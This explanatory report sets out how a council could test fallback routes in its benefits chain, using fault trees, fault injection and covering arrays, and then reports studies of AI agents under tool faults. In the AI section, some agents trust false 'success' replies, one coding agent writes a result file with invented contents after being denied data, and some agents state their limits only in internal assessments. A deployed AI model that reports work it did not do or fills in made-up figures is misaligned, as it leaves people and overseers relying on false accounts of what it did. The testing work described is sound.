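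Failures that take several events to trigger are common in heavily tested software. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) studied 198 user-reported failures in five widely used data storage and processing systems. Only 23% needed a single event, while 50% needed two and 17% needed three. Many of these events were ordinary actions, such as starting a service or saving a file, so the figures overstate how often two things had to break. Still, they suggest that a council can find most of its problems by testing small combinations, if it picks the right ones.

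### Sets of faults that cut every route

The map of the chain shows which combinations to pick. The tenant has two routes to her money:

- The automated route needs the notice, chat agent, document store, identity service, eligibility model and payment run.
- The human route needs the notice, telephone line, staff case system and payment run.

A set of faults strands her if it breaks at least one component on each route. With the initials N, C, D, I, E and P for the automated route, and T and S for the telephone line and staff case system, she is stranded when

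(N or C or D or I or E or P) and (N or T or S or P)

fail, which simplifies to

N or P or [(C or D or I or E) and (T or S)]

So a single fault in either the notice or the payment run cuts both routes. Eight pairs of faults also cut both routes. Each pair combines a fault in one of four components on the automated route with a fault in one of two on the human route.

Now suppose staff need the identity service to confirm who is calling. The identity service then belongs to both routes, and three single faults and six pairs strand her. The total has fallen from ten sets to nine, but this is not an improvement, because an identity service outage, which used to be harmless by itself, now strands everyone who depends on the service.

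Safety engineers do the same analysis with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from an unwanted event and branches down to the failures that could cause it. *BFL* (2022) defines a minimal cut set as a set of failures that causes the unwanted event and contains no smaller set that also does. The tenant's ten sets are minimal cut sets. A broken payment run combined with a broken chat agent also strands her, but that set isn't minimal because the broken payment run is enough by itself. *Fault Trees, Decision Trees, And Binary Decision Diagrams* (2023) notes that small cut sets point to a system's vulnerabilities.

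The council can use the count to compare repairs before paying for any of them. For example, it could open a counter where the tenant can hand in her payslip.

| Map | Single faults | Pairs | Sets of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original map | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Staff also need the identity service | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Original map plus a counter that uses the staff case system | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Original map plus a counter that works on paper | 2 | 0 | 8 |
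| Original map plus a default payment scheduled in advance | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A counter that shares the staff case system removes only four of the eight fault pairs. With a paper-based counter, a third fault has to be added to each of the eight pairs before she has no route left. The default payment does best because it depends only on the payment run, but it covers only one month.

It is also worth repeating the count by operator, since a supplier's bankruptcy or a cyber attack can take down everything one organisation runs. The tenant's eight components have five operators. The council runs the notice, the payment run and the staff case system, so its own failure strands her. So does a failure of the call-centre contractor together with any one of the other three. (The probability of such shared causes is a separate calculation.)

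Eight components can be worked through on paper, but larger systems need software. *FastFI* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the smallest sets of faults that break a request to an online service. It uses the same kind of formula, with one bracket for each alternative route, "or" inside the brackets and "and" between them. For a request with four routes of 30 components each, a general-purpose solver could take more than 164,661 seconds, or almost two days. FastFI's own method takes advantage of how few components alternative routes usually share. On four research systems, it cut the total time for finding and testing faults by an average of 76%.

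### Working back from a good outcome

The list of dangerous sets is only as good as the map. In 2015 Peter Alvaro, Joshua Rosen and Joseph Hellerstein published a method called lineage-driven fault injection, which can start with an incomplete map and improve it. Their paper, quoted in MaisonBisson's *Improving automated fault injection*, describes a tool that "chooses only those failures that could have affected a known good outcome". Alvaro, Andrus and colleagues (2016), in *Automating Failure Testing Research at Internet Scale*, describe how Netflix adapted it. In outline, the method works like this:

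1. Take a request that succeeded, and list every component that helped.
2. Work out which faults could have prevented the success, and inject one of them.
3. If the customer gets an error, report a bug.
4. If the customer gets a good result anyway, find out what took over and add it to the map as another route. From then on, inject the original fault only together with a fault on the new route.

Each experiment therefore either finds a problem or rules out many later experiments. At Netflix, opening the app involved dozens of services and hundreds of places where something could fail. Testing every combination would have taken about 2¹⁰⁰ experiments. The method needed just under 200 experiments to cover the possibilities it had identified, and it found 11 new critical failures, several of which occurred only with a combination of faults.

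In one experiment, Netflix disabled a store of ready-made film lists, but the app still opened because other services rebuilt them. Similarly, the council's testers might switch off the staff case system and the document store, and predict from the map that the tenant will be stranded. She might still get her money because an officer walks her payslip to a colleague in payments. The council should add that route to its map only if another officer would do the same next time.

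An unexpected failure is more urgent. If she is stranded when the testers switch off only the identity service, the desk must depend on that service in a way nobody had mapped.

Netflix ran its experiments on a small fraction of its real customers, and the worst result was usually that they couldn't watch a film that evening. The council should start with simulated tenants in a test copy of the chain. The copy needs a clock that testers can move forward, because a single run covers ten days.

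### Choosing the runs

The council could test the eight components in several ways.

| Method | Runs | What the council gets |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination | 256 | A complete answer, with a great deal of repetition |
| Single faults and pairs | 36 | Every dangerous set on the original map |
| Pairwise covering array | 6 | Every pair at least once, among many other faults |

Testing all 256 combinations is possible but wasteful. According to the map, 237 of them cut both routes, and nearly all of those are one of the ten dangerous sets plus irrelevant faults. The other 19, including the one with no faults, leave her a way through.

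The 8 single faults and 28 pairs are a much better choice. The council can also leave out the 13 pairs that include the notice or the payment run, since either fault strands her on its own. That leaves 23 runs: the 8 single faults, the 8 dangerous pairs and 7 pairs that should be harmless. Those last 7 are worth running because they test whether the map is correct. For instance, if the chat agent and eligibility model fail together, the telephone route should still work.

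This list is valid only until the first repair. If the council adds a manual way to pay people when the payment run fails, that failure no longer strands the tenant by itself, and the pairs that include it now need testing.

Random faults are a poor substitute for chosen combinations because they rarely produce a particular pair of failures on its own. If each of eight components independently has a 10% chance of being down in a run, a particular pair fails while the other six work in 0.1² × 0.9⁶ of runs, or about one in 190.

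### Why the six-run array misleads

A pairwise covering array is a table of runs in which every two factors take every combination of values at least once. For any two components in the tenant's chain, the table includes a run where both work, a run where both are down, and runs where each is down while the other works. *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) shows that six runs are enough for up to ten components that are either working or down.

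Dwyer and Stevens (2022), in *Covering arrays*, document a simple construction. Everything works in run 1. Each component is then down in three of the other five runs, with a different three for each component. Any two different sets of three runs out of five overlap in at least one run, and each includes a run that the other doesn't, so every combination appears. For the tenant, one such array looks like this:

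| Run | Components that are down |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Notice, chat agent, document store, identity service, payment run |
| 3 | Notice, eligibility model, payment run, telephone line, staff case system |
| 4 | Chat agent, document store, eligibility model, telephone line |
| 5 | Notice, chat agent, identity service, eligibility model, staff case system |
| 6 | Document store, identity service, payment run, telephone line, staff case system |

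The tenant is stranded in all five runs with faults, but the council learns very little from this. In runs 2, 3 and 5 she never hears about the suspension, so she has no reason to open the chat, upload a payslip or call, and the other broken components have no effect. In run 6 she can't be paid whatever else happens. A report could still truthfully state that the council had covered every pair of faults, because all eight dangerous pairs appear in the runs.

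Only run 4 leaves both the notice and the payment run working. It contains three dangerous pairs, so a tester cannot tell from its result which of them mattered. The other five pairs appear only in runs where the notice or the payment run is also down. Rearranging the columns would not help much, because any array built this way has one of those two components down in at least four of the five runs.

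Software testers call this input masking. In *Combinatorial Testing with Constraints for Negative Test Cases*, Fögen and Lichter (2018) explain that the first invalid value often triggers a program's error handling, so the program never checks the others. They recommend putting exactly one invalid value, or one invalid combination, in each test of error handling. In an example from an insurance company, a standard tool produced 96 tests that each broke 3.4 rules on average. Fögen and Lichter's version needed 117 tests, but none broke more than one rule. The council can do the equivalent by injecting one minimal cut set per run and leaving everything else working.

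Covering arrays are still useful for conditions that make a case harder without blocking it, such as a busy desk or a claimant who works during office hours. With up to ten such yes-or-no conditions, six runs cover every pair, so testing all ten dangerous sets would take 60 runs. A covering array cannot identify which combination caused a bad result, as *Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2023) points out, although an extension called a locating array can. For a test this small, repeating the failed run and changing one condition at a time is simpler.

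### Order, duration and partial faults

So far each component has been either working or down for the whole run. The tenant's case lasts ten days, so when a fault occurs can matter as much as which component it affects.

Suppose she gets home on Monday, day six, after the desk has closed, and her payslip has to arrive by the end of Tuesday. If the document store is down on both days and the telephone line only on Tuesday, her upload fails on Monday evening and her call fails the next day, so she is stranded. If instead the telephone line is down on both days and the store only on Tuesday, her upload works on Monday evening and she never notices either fault. Both components are down on Tuesday in each case, and only the order in which they failed differs. Yuan and colleagues found that the order of events mattered in 88% of the failures that required more than one event, so the council should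 run each dangerous pair in both orders.

The most useful fault durations to test are those near a limit. A two-day fault in the payment run is harmless if it starts on a Friday and ends before the next batch, but a ten-minute fault at noon on Thursday can be too long. The latest safe moments on the map show when to start a fault, and suppliers' contracts show how long it should last. For example, if the contractor has two working days to repair the eligibility model, the council should test a fault of two full working days.

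Partial faults are often worse than total ones, because the fallback may not start. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) tests with seven kinds of detectable fault and, separately, with answers that are wrong but plausible. In the document store, some of these would look as follows.

| Fault | What the tenant's case meets |
|---|---|
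| Unavailable | The upload page does not open |
| Timeout | The upload runs for minutes and then stops |
| Partial response | The store passes on page one of a two-page payslip |
| Stale information | The eligibility model receives last month's payslip |
| Contradictory evidence | The store holds two payslips with different amounts |
| Wrong but plausible | The page shows "received" and the store has saved nothing |

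An unavailable page sends her to the telephone. A false "received" does the opposite, since she thinks she has finished. He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SSCBench*, inject a fault of this kind into an airline booking system, where the software suppresses a change to a reservation and still reports success. (How AI agents respond to it needs its own tests.)

A fault can also affect only one kind of request. On 18 September 2025, a firewall upgrade at the Australian telephone company Optus blocked calls to 000, the emergency number, across several states. The network automatically rerouted ordinary calls that would have used the same firewall, but not emergency calls, according to Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025). A tester who made an ordinary call that morning would have concluded that the fallback worked. The council should test the exact request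 that matters, such as lifting a suspension, as well as whether an officer can open a file.

### Load and differences between people

A simulated tenant who calls a quiet desk will get an answer in seconds, but a real tenant could be far back in a long queue when the identity service fails. BT's recovery platform, for example, had too little capacity for a level of demand that Ofcom thought BT could reasonably have expected. The simplest way to test for this is to add simulated callers until the queue is as long as it would be in a real fault. If that would take up too many staff, the testers can make the simulated tenant wait for the calculated queue time instead.

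A difference between people can act like a permanent fault. A tenant who cannot use the telephone has already lost the human route on the original map, so a single fault in the notice, chat agent, document store, identity service, eligibility model or payment run strands her. For someone who can use the telephone, two of these six faults are dangerous alone and the other four are harmless. During BT's outage, people with hearing or speech difficulties lost the text relay service and could not make any calls, even to friends.

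The tenant who has changed her number cannot pass the identity check, so any one of four faults strands her, even if the desk doesn't ask for the code.

The council should therefore recalculate the dangerous sets for each kind of person on its list. These people's characteristics don't belong in the covering array with the busy desk, because one that blocks a route would mask the others, as a broken notice does.

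### The pass rule

A test needs a rule for what counts as success, and the easiest things to measure are poor choices. Alvaro and colleagues first considered using the status code that Netflix's servers returned with each response, but requests that ended in an error for the customer often returned the success code, "200 OK". They instead used reports from customers' devices, which showed whether someone could browse and play a film.

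A ticket from the council, like a "200 OK" response, doesn't show that the person's problem was solved. During the Optus outage, 455 of 605 emergency calls failed, according to the Australian news agency AAP, and five people told an Optus call centre that their emergency calls weren't working. The independent review, quoted in The Nightly's *Optus triple-0 failure*, found that the call centre checked that callers were not in immediate danger and then looked for a fault in their phones or the nearby network. Nobody escalated the problem. Their calls to the call centre would still have passed a test that only required reaching a person.

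The rule should depend on what the simulated tenant has before the harm deadline. Each run gets one of four results.

- Pass: her money is in the test bank account, or she has a refusal with reasons and her request for a review has reached an officer who can reverse it, or she has a remedy.
- Held: the default payment has arrived but the council has not decided her case. The run continues to her next rent date.
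- Fail: she has none of these. A reference number, a place in a queue or a message that an officer has her case makes no difference.
- Not exercised: a fault did not take effect, or she never met it.

"Held" needs its own result because the default payment keeps the tenant safe that month whether or not the chat agent and the desk work. If the payment goes out on day nine in every run, the testers learn nothing about either one. It is best to run each pair first with the default payment switched off, then with it on.

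Marking a run "not exercised" keeps it from counting as a pass when the fault was never triggered. He et al. count a fault as triggered only when it has taken effect and the AI agent has received the faulty result. If the tenant uploads her payslip on Monday evening and the store fails on Tuesday, she gets her money, but the run doesn't test recovery from that fault. The council should, however, count a missing result as a failure. Netflix did this because it found that some injected faults also broke error reporting.

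To filter out false alarms, Netflix reported a bug only if more than 75% of the affected requests failed. That threshold would be wrong for a council, where a fault that strands one tenant in ten is serious and every failed run deserves an explanation.

The tester also has to decide how persistent the simulated tenant is. A tenant who tries every channel every hour, and knows that the counter accepts payslips, will rarely be stranded. When He and colleagues check that an agent could have discovered a fault, they allow only information that the agent could have got from the task. The simulated tenant should likewise know only what she has learned from the notice and the service. The tester has to fix her patience before the run, for example at one upload, two calls a day and ten minutes on hold. These limits are partly guesswork, so the council should vary them and record them with the result.

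Such a rule makes the desk's result depend on other teams, and a manager may object that it blames the desk for their failures. But the tenant's rent depends on those teams too. The record of events in each run shows which component failed first, which is enough to assign the repair to the right team.

### How many runs are enough

If the map predicts that a pair of faults will strand the tenant, a single run can confirm it. After a repair, it is harder for the council to show that stranding has become rare.

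Suppose n runs end without a stranding. If the true rate of stranding is π, the probability of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − π)ⁿ. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, use this to find the highest rate that is still consistent with the result. At 95% confidence, that rate solves (1 − π)ⁿ = 0.05, so

π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

To support a rate below 1%, the council needs

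n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

or 299 runs without a single stranding. If the true rate were 1% or more, a clean result like that would turn up less than 5% of the time.

| Runs with no stranding | Highest rate still consistent with the result |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The rule of three is a shortcut that divides 3 by the number of runs, which gives 1% for 300 runs. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for more than 30 patients.

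Ten clean runs are weak evidence, but doing 299 runs is feasible. If each takes an officer six minutes, the total is about 30 staff hours. Even if all 299 are clean, the failure rate could still be just under 1%, which would leave nearly 10 of every 1,000 people affected by the pair of faults stranded.

If one run ends in a stranding, the council can't discard it and carry on to 299. A plan that allows for one failure needs 473 runs to support the same 1% figure, and the council has to choose that plan before testing starts. Usually it will want to repair the cause and begin again.

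The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, and software tests often aren't. In Yuan and colleagues' study, 74% of the failures were deterministic, meaning the same sequence of inputs always produced them. Simulating the same tenant 299 times with the same timing would be little better than simulating her once. The council should draw the people, start times, durations and levels of load at random from the range it cares about, ideally in the proportions it sees among real claimants. Runs that testers choose because they look dangerous are better for finding problems, but they can't be used to estimate the failure rate, so the two sets need separate totals. Runs with the result "not exercised" don't count towards the 299.

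Even then, the 1% applies only to the conditions in the test, so it does not cover fault combinations that nobody injected. If the 299 runs cover ten dangerous sets equally, each set has about 30 runs, which alone support only a rate below 9.5% for that set. If 15 of the simulated tenants have changed their number, the rate for people like them could be as high as 18%.

When a medical study reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* suggests asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, and how many patients they followed and for how long. Both questions also apply to fallback tests. A test that stops when an officer accepts the case would find no strandings in 299 runs or in 3,000, because it ends before the rent is due.

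### A test record for one pair

The record of a run should let someone else repeat it and check the result. This example uses invented results and covers the document store and the telephone line.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Versions | Software version of each component, version of the map, random seed |
| Faults | The store shows "received" and saves nothing. The telephone line drops every call after the menu. |
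| Reason for this pair | The store is on the automated route and the telephone line is on the human route |
| Timing | Store: Monday 9 a.m. to Wednesday 9 a.m. Telephone line: Tuesday 8 a.m. to Thursday 1 p.m. |
| Other conditions | Ordinary load, default payment switched off, no counter |
| Simulated tenant | Current phone number on file, free at lunchtime and after 6 p.m. She uploads once, calls up to twice a day and holds for ten minutes. |
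| What she knows | The suspension notice and whatever the service tells her during the run |
| Deadlines | Payslip by the end of Tuesday, decision by the end of Wednesday, payment run at noon on Thursday, rent due on Friday |
| Prediction from the map | Stranded |
| Proof of the faults | The store's log shows an upload and no saved file. The telephone log shows four dropped calls. |
| Monday | At 6:10 p.m. she uploads her payslip and sees "received" |
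| Tuesday and Wednesday | She calls twice each lunchtime to check, and every call drops |
| Thursday | The payment run leaves her out |
| Friday | She has no money, no decision and no remedy |
| Result | Fail |
| What the council's dashboard showed | One successful upload, no complaint and no open ticket |
| Repair | Compare receipts with saved files every hour, text anyone whose file is missing, and open a counter |
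| Owner of the repair | A named officer, with a date for the retest |

The dashboard entry is worth recording in every failed run. In this run, it shows that the council would not have known about the tenant, so the repair has to include a way to find her as well as another way to hand in the payslip.

The random seed is the starting number from which the testing software generates its random choices. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators* uses the same seeds for every system it compares, so that each one faces matching faults. The council can likewise reuse its seeds to put the repaired chain through the same bad week. In the retest, the hourly comparison shows at 7 p.m. on Monday that the file is missing, and the council texts the tenant, asking her to bring her payslip to the counter by the end of Tuesday. She hands it in at lunchtime. An officer reinstates the benefit on Wednesday, the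 payment leaves on Thursday, and she can pay her rent on Friday.

After that one pass, the council should run the repaired chain with randomly chosen tenants and timings, and repeat the tests it passed before the repair, because a fix for one fault can make another worse. Optus, for example, once cut a timer for emergency calls from 600 seconds to 10 to help certain phones retry after a failed call. According to Surfing Complexity, the review of the 2025 outage found that this setting was the only significant difference between how Optus and other Australian networks handled emergency calls. Optus has since changed it back to 600.

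## Test the AI agents while things around them fail

In the tests so far, the chat agent was either working or down. But a working agent can also do harm when something it depends on breaks. If the document store fails while the tenant is uploading her payslip, the agent might try again, send her to the human desk, give up, or tell her the payslip has arrived. To find out what the agent does, the council has to keep it running while making the systems it depends on fail.

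### How to build the test

The test needs a simulated person, simulated tools, a fault between the agent and one of the tools, and a check of what has changed by the end.

A second language model can play the person, using a profile that the agent never sees. *HoosierHelp* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses such profiles to test agents that help people in Indiana find social services. Each profile lists what the person needs, where and when they can go, and which alternatives they would accept. The simulated person reveals a fact only if the agent asks about it. The tenant's profile would include her payslip, her new phone number, her rent date and the limits of her patience.

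A tool is anything the agent can call to get information or change a record, such as "save this document". *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) gives agents four small services to use: a calendar, a flight-booking system, a support desk and a shop. Software wrapped around every tool intercepts each call and randomly passes it on, returns an error or alters the reply.

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the tool and appears to each as the other. Testers do not have to change the agent or the tool, which suits a council that gets its agent from a supplier. The proxy also logs every fault it delivers.

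When a test ends, ordinary code checks the records. In Gupta's travel tasks, the reservation has to be confirmed and in the right passenger's name, whatever the agent said. The council can check the tenant's case against its pass rule in the same way, but it should also compare the records with what the agent told her.

| | The agent tells her the payslip arrived | The agent tells her it did not |
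|---|---|---|
| The store has the payslip | She can wait for the decision | She makes an unnecessary trip to the counter |
| The store does not have it | She stops trying and misses her rent | She can still use the counter, if she knows about it |

Some simulated faults should occur after the tool has acted. When Gupta's wrapper simulates a temporary fault, such as a timeout, it returns the error without running the tool, so trying again is always safe. But if the bank has paid the tenant £150 and its reply was lost, trying again could pay her twice. Xu's crash trials included this kind of fault.

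### Repeated runs

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so an agent can solve a case in one run and fail the same case in the next. Researchers write passᵏ for the probability that all k runs of a case succeed. If every run has the same independent chance p of success, then

passᵏ = pᵏ

Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of runs. If every case fails one time in ten, all eight runs of a case succeed only 43% of the time. If one case in ten always fails and the rest never do, all eight runs succeed in 90% of cases. A tenant who tries again tomorrow will probably get through in the first situation, but in the second, trying again is useless for the people affected, who may well have something in common, such as a changed surname.

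The council should therefore run each simulated tenant several times and count failing tenants as well as failing runs.

### When a fault test proves nothing

In 101 of 141 runs of the airline test by He and colleagues, agents treated a false report that a reservation had changed as true. How strongly this suggests that agents ignore the facts depends on what each agent had seen by then.

- In 57 runs, the agent never saw the unchanged reservation.
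- In 27, it saw the reservation only after it had relied on the false report.
- In 17, it saw the reservation first and relied on the false report anyway.

Only the 17 runs show an agent disregarding evidence it already had. In the other 84, agents trusted a confirmation without checking it, which has a different remedy. When He and colleagues removed a cue that prompted agents to read the reservation back, the number that did so fell from 61 of 115 to 18, and the number that relied on the false report rose from 76 to all 115. The council could add an instruction to the document store's reply telling the agent to look up the file before confirming anything to the tenant.

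A fault may also never reach the agent. Iannillo and colleagues ran 450 tests with faults switched on, but no fault was delivered in 55 of them. In 29 of these the agent had not called a tool, and in the other 26 the proxy had selected an intermittent fault that never occurred. One agent converted units from memory and scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task. Answering from memory is fairly harmless for unit conversion, but a benefits agent that does it has not looked at the tenant's file. Leaving out the 55 tests increases the measured drop in task scores from 60% to 67%.

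Several simple controls help to identify runs like these.

| Problem | Control |
|---|---|
| The fault did not reach the agent | Log each fault on delivery, and mark the run "not exercised" if there is none |
| The agent never used the affected information | Record the first message or action that depends on it |
| The agent cannot do the task even on a good day | Run the case without a fault first |
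| The proxy itself disrupts the case | Run it with the proxy in place and no fault |
| The agent had no way to discover the fault | Show at least one check it could have made with its own tools |

The last control matters when the council assigns the repair. If the document store returns "received" and has no way to look up a file, even a careful agent cannot detect that a file was lost. The tenant is still stranded, so the run counts as a service failure, but replacing the agent will not fix it.

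### Try again, change something or stop

The right response to an error depends on its cause. An agent may need to try again after a dropped connection, correct the request if a date is missing, or tell the person and get help if permission is refused. Agents often choose the wrong response, and the studies disagree about which way they err.

Iannillo and colleagues based their mix of faults on 57,240 public discussion threads about tools that agents use. About 71% of the injected faults were explicit errors, and 91% were permanent. The average task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Agents generally treated permanent faults as temporary and retried with small changes. The mix is probably harsher than ordinary service, since people are more likely to report a fault that persists than one that clears by itself.

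Gupta's results look much better. A simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 explicit errors (81%), and one that reflected on its mistakes recovered from 35 of 52 (67%). With so few errors, the gap could be due to chance. The errors were of kinds that retrying can fix, such as timeouts and rate limits, so the result does not contradict Iannillo's. These figures come from tests with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now an old model.

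The clearest disagreement is with *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026), which found too little retrying. Woo and colleagues tested 13 open models, which anyone can download and run. In their first study, five of the six main models repeated the call after a temporary error in at most 37% of cases. The scoring may explain part of the difference, since Woo and colleagues counted only an exact repeat as correct, while Iannillo's agents tended to change something each time. Neither group's agents were good at telling a temporary fault from a permanent one.

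Woo and colleagues mainly tested whether it matters how an error reaches the model. They kept the wording of a note about the error the same and changed its place in the conversation. For errors that retrying could not fix, Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped in 95% of cases when it got the plain error. It stopped in only 2% when the software deleted the failed attempt and added the note to the earlier request, but in every case when the software kept the failed attempt and put the note in a new message after it. A supplier could therefore break an agent's recovery by changing how the conversation is assembled, without changing the model. The council should rerun its tests after any such change.

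Keeping the attempt and adding a new message raised success on explicit errors in one benchmark by 14.2 points for small models and 10.5 for larger ones, but made no measurable difference in another. Software given the exact type of each injected fault did better still, by 17 to 19 points, so the council's tools should report whether an error is temporary, correctable or final. The researchers warn that advice to retry can duplicate a payment, so the tools also need a code for "outcome unknown".

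The most worrying result comes from a small test in which a coding agent had to fetch data and write a result file, but the data service denied it access. Without the added note, the agent reported the problem in 7 of 12 runs. In the other 5, it wrote a result file whose contents it must have made up. With the note, it reported the problem in all 12 runs and wrote no file. At the council, the equivalent would be an agent that cannot open the tenant's income record and fills in a figure anyway.

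The studies also score honesty differently. In one of Iannillo's runs, the agent scored zero after admitting that a map tool was unavailable and offering to try something else. One of the benchmarks Woo and colleagues used counts stopping as a success when a fault is permanent. Neither score fits the tenant's situation. An honest "I can't do this" is much better for her than an invented figure, but it helps her only if an officer then takes the case.

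### A larger model or a second route

A larger model, which a supplier may offer as the fix, may not handle faults any better. Iannillo and colleagues compared two sizes of the same open model, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, and found no detectable difference in how much of their fault-free score they kept under faults. The larger one finished 91.1% of tasks under faults and the smaller one 95.6%. The results are too uncertain to rule out a useful advantage for either size, and two models from one family are weak evidence about the strongest models.

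*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared changing the model with changing the route that information takes. In the systems tested, several agents pass messages to one another. For example, a worker agent collects evidence, another agent checks it and a final agent decides. The researchers dropped, delayed, altered or cut short these messages, or replaced them with old ones. They applied 15,882 faults across 100 tasks, three models and three arrangements of agents.

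Two arrangements had a single route for the evidence, and about 3% of their runs with faults succeeded. In the third, the worker also sent its evidence directly to the agent that decides, and 53% succeeded. In 1,408 matched cases, switching to the third arrangement turned 19% to 27% of failures into successes, while switching models did so for 0.2% to 4.5%.

The size of that advantage partly reflects the experiment's design, in which most faults hit the usual handoff of evidence while the extra route carried a copy made before the fault. When the fault came earlier and both routes relied on the same damaged information, the advantage was below one percentage point. In a smaller follow-up, none of 18 runs succeeded when every route carried a corrupted message, even with protection. Extra routes for agents, like extra routes for the tenant, fail when they all share a fault.

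For some tasks, Zhou and colleagues required the expected evidence as well as the right answer, so the low success rates do not show how often a user would have received a wrong answer. One failed run had the correct answer but lacked three required pieces of evidence.

About 21% of the failures with complete records showed no sign of trouble when the fault occurred, but the share was 76% for messages that arrived with part of their content missing. The extra route reduced these silent failures only from 17.6% of runs to 16.6%. If the document store passes on only page one of the tenant's two-page payslip, the agents may well continue as if they had the whole document.

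The remedy depends on what went wrong. Of 106 failures in a test of protective measures, resending lost messages and ignoring duplicates recovered 72, while checking the evidence and fetching it again recovered only the other 34. For the payslip, resending the same incomplete message would not help. The council should check the number of pages, the name and the month, then fetch the file from the store again if something is missing.

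The choice of model matters. In all 29 of its runs in the airline test, GPT-5.6-luna saw the unchanged reservation before it first used the reported change, and it relied on the false report in only one. DeepSeek-v4-pro never saw the unchanged reservation in its 30 runs and relied on the false report every time. Models may differ more in whether they check than in how well they manage once the information is gone. The council should test the model it plans to use, with its own tools.

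The language model itself can also fail. Zhou and colleagues describe AgentChaos, a test that alters the model's replies before they reach the rest of the agent. Woo and colleagues report that the share of tasks solved at the first attempt fell by up to 50 points in AgentChaos tests. An agent whose model is returning damaged replies may be unable to ask for help, so the council needs some escalation triggers, such as the time limit, in separate software.

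### When the search finds nothing

A person can be stuck even when every tool works. Li and colleagues built a database of 3,971 services from Indiana's public directory and tested seven models on 240 simulated people. In half of the cases, no service met the person's first choice of conditions. The person would accept an alternative, but mentioned it only if the agent asked. "Fallback" here means a second search rather than a transfer to a human. The agent has to notice that the first search found nothing, ask which condition the person could relax, and change only that one.

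The agents, built on seven models, chose the right service in an average of 74% of cases when the first search could succeed and 43% when it could not. GPT-5.4 did best on the harder cases, at 56%. Some agents treated the empty result as final. Others widened the search too far or forgot details the person had already given.

Impatience in the simulated person barely lowered the agents' average success rate, from 75% with cooperative people to 73%. But when the person contradicted herself once about a relevant fact, such as whether Thursday mornings suited her, the rate fell to 26%. A follow-up question would have resolved the contradiction, but the agents rarely asked one.

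Checking only the final choice can also miss mistakes. The best model found the right service in 68% of cases, but no model recorded all of the person's requirements correctly in more than 39%. An agent that fails to record that the person has no car may still happen to pick a service within walking distance.

The scoring accepts only one answer for each need, while a real person might be happy with several. A more basic limit is that the agent can finish a case only by recommending a service. If it detects that it cannot help and that a member of staff should take over, it has no way to hand over the case.

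### When technical, human and staffing problems pile up

In *Finishing the Task Is Not Enough*, Bai, Ding and Taylor (2026) let agents turn to staff, and the agents did so more often as conditions worsened. The September 2026 study based its 12 tasks on interviews and design work with healthcare staff. The tasks included registering emergency patients, verifying the identity of care residents and monitoring sleep patients overnight. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each went through every task five times, producing 120 simulated histories.

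Each history had a light, a medium and a heavy phase. Every phase added a technical problem, a message from or about the patient, and news about staffing or queues, while the earlier problems stayed unsolved. In one history, a patient with a cut finger was checking in at an emergency department.

| Phase | Technical problem | Patient | Department | Agent's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | One timeout while saving data | Calm | 3 waiting | Retry and carry on registering |
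| Medium | Second timeout, server slow | Anxious, bandage soaked | 5 waiting, other terminals affected | Call clinical staff and record the basics locally |
| Heavy | Data saving has failed completely | Distressed, hand going numb | 8 waiting, manual fallback unavailable | Send an urgent alert to the charge nurse, stop registering and notify IT |

In each phase, the agent wrote an action plan and a separate assessment of the situation. One researcher coded all the texts, consulting two other AI models on unclear cases, and a second researcher reviewed the coding. These are the results for the action plans.

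| Plans out of 120 that included | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own fallback for the task | 104 | 59 | 31 |
| Any request for human support | 10 | 111 | 120 |
| A task that only a human could complete | 0 | 54 | 88 |
| A specific request to a named role or team | 5 | 59 | 62 |
| Contact with at least two different functions | 0 | 61 | 86 |
| Specialised help beyond the agent's role | 6 | 23 | 49 |

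Relying more on people is often the right choice. For example, a registration agent should call a nurse when a patient's hand goes numb. But services should be concerned that 58 of the 120 heavy plans asked for human support without assigning a specific task to any identifiable role or team. In a busy department, everyone can easily assume that someone else has answered a general call for help.

The agents' limits also appeared less often in the plans than in the assessments. In the heavy phase, 34 plans and 62 assessments stated outright that the agent could not do something. Claude Opus 4.8 accounted for the difference, with 12 plans and 46 assessments, while GPT-5.5 stated its limits slightly more often in its plans than in its assessments. If an agent notes its limits only in an internal assessment, the patient may keep relying on it.

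Bai and colleagues also ran two comparison sets of 120 histories each, one with only technical problems and one with technical and patient problems. The models rated their own workload on a scale from 0 to 100. From light to heavy, the rating rose by 26.3 points with technical problems alone, 30.0 with patient problems added, and 36.5 with all three kinds of problem. Technical problems alone produced 72% of the full rise.

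These comparisons cover only workload and mood ratings, which come from a questionnaire and do not measure what an agent can handle. Bai and colleagues do not report how many plans in the comparison sets depended on staff, so it is unclear whether the rise from 0 to 88 needed all three kinds of problem or would have happened with technical faults alone. The problems also became more severe from phase to phase, and the scripts removed some of the other ways to recover, so part of the shift towards staff was built into the scenarios.

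More importantly, the agents only wrote plans. No software carried them out, and nobody tested whether the nurse was free, saw the alert or accepted the patient. A plan to alert the charge nurse could therefore look sound even if she was too busy treating two emergencies to respond.

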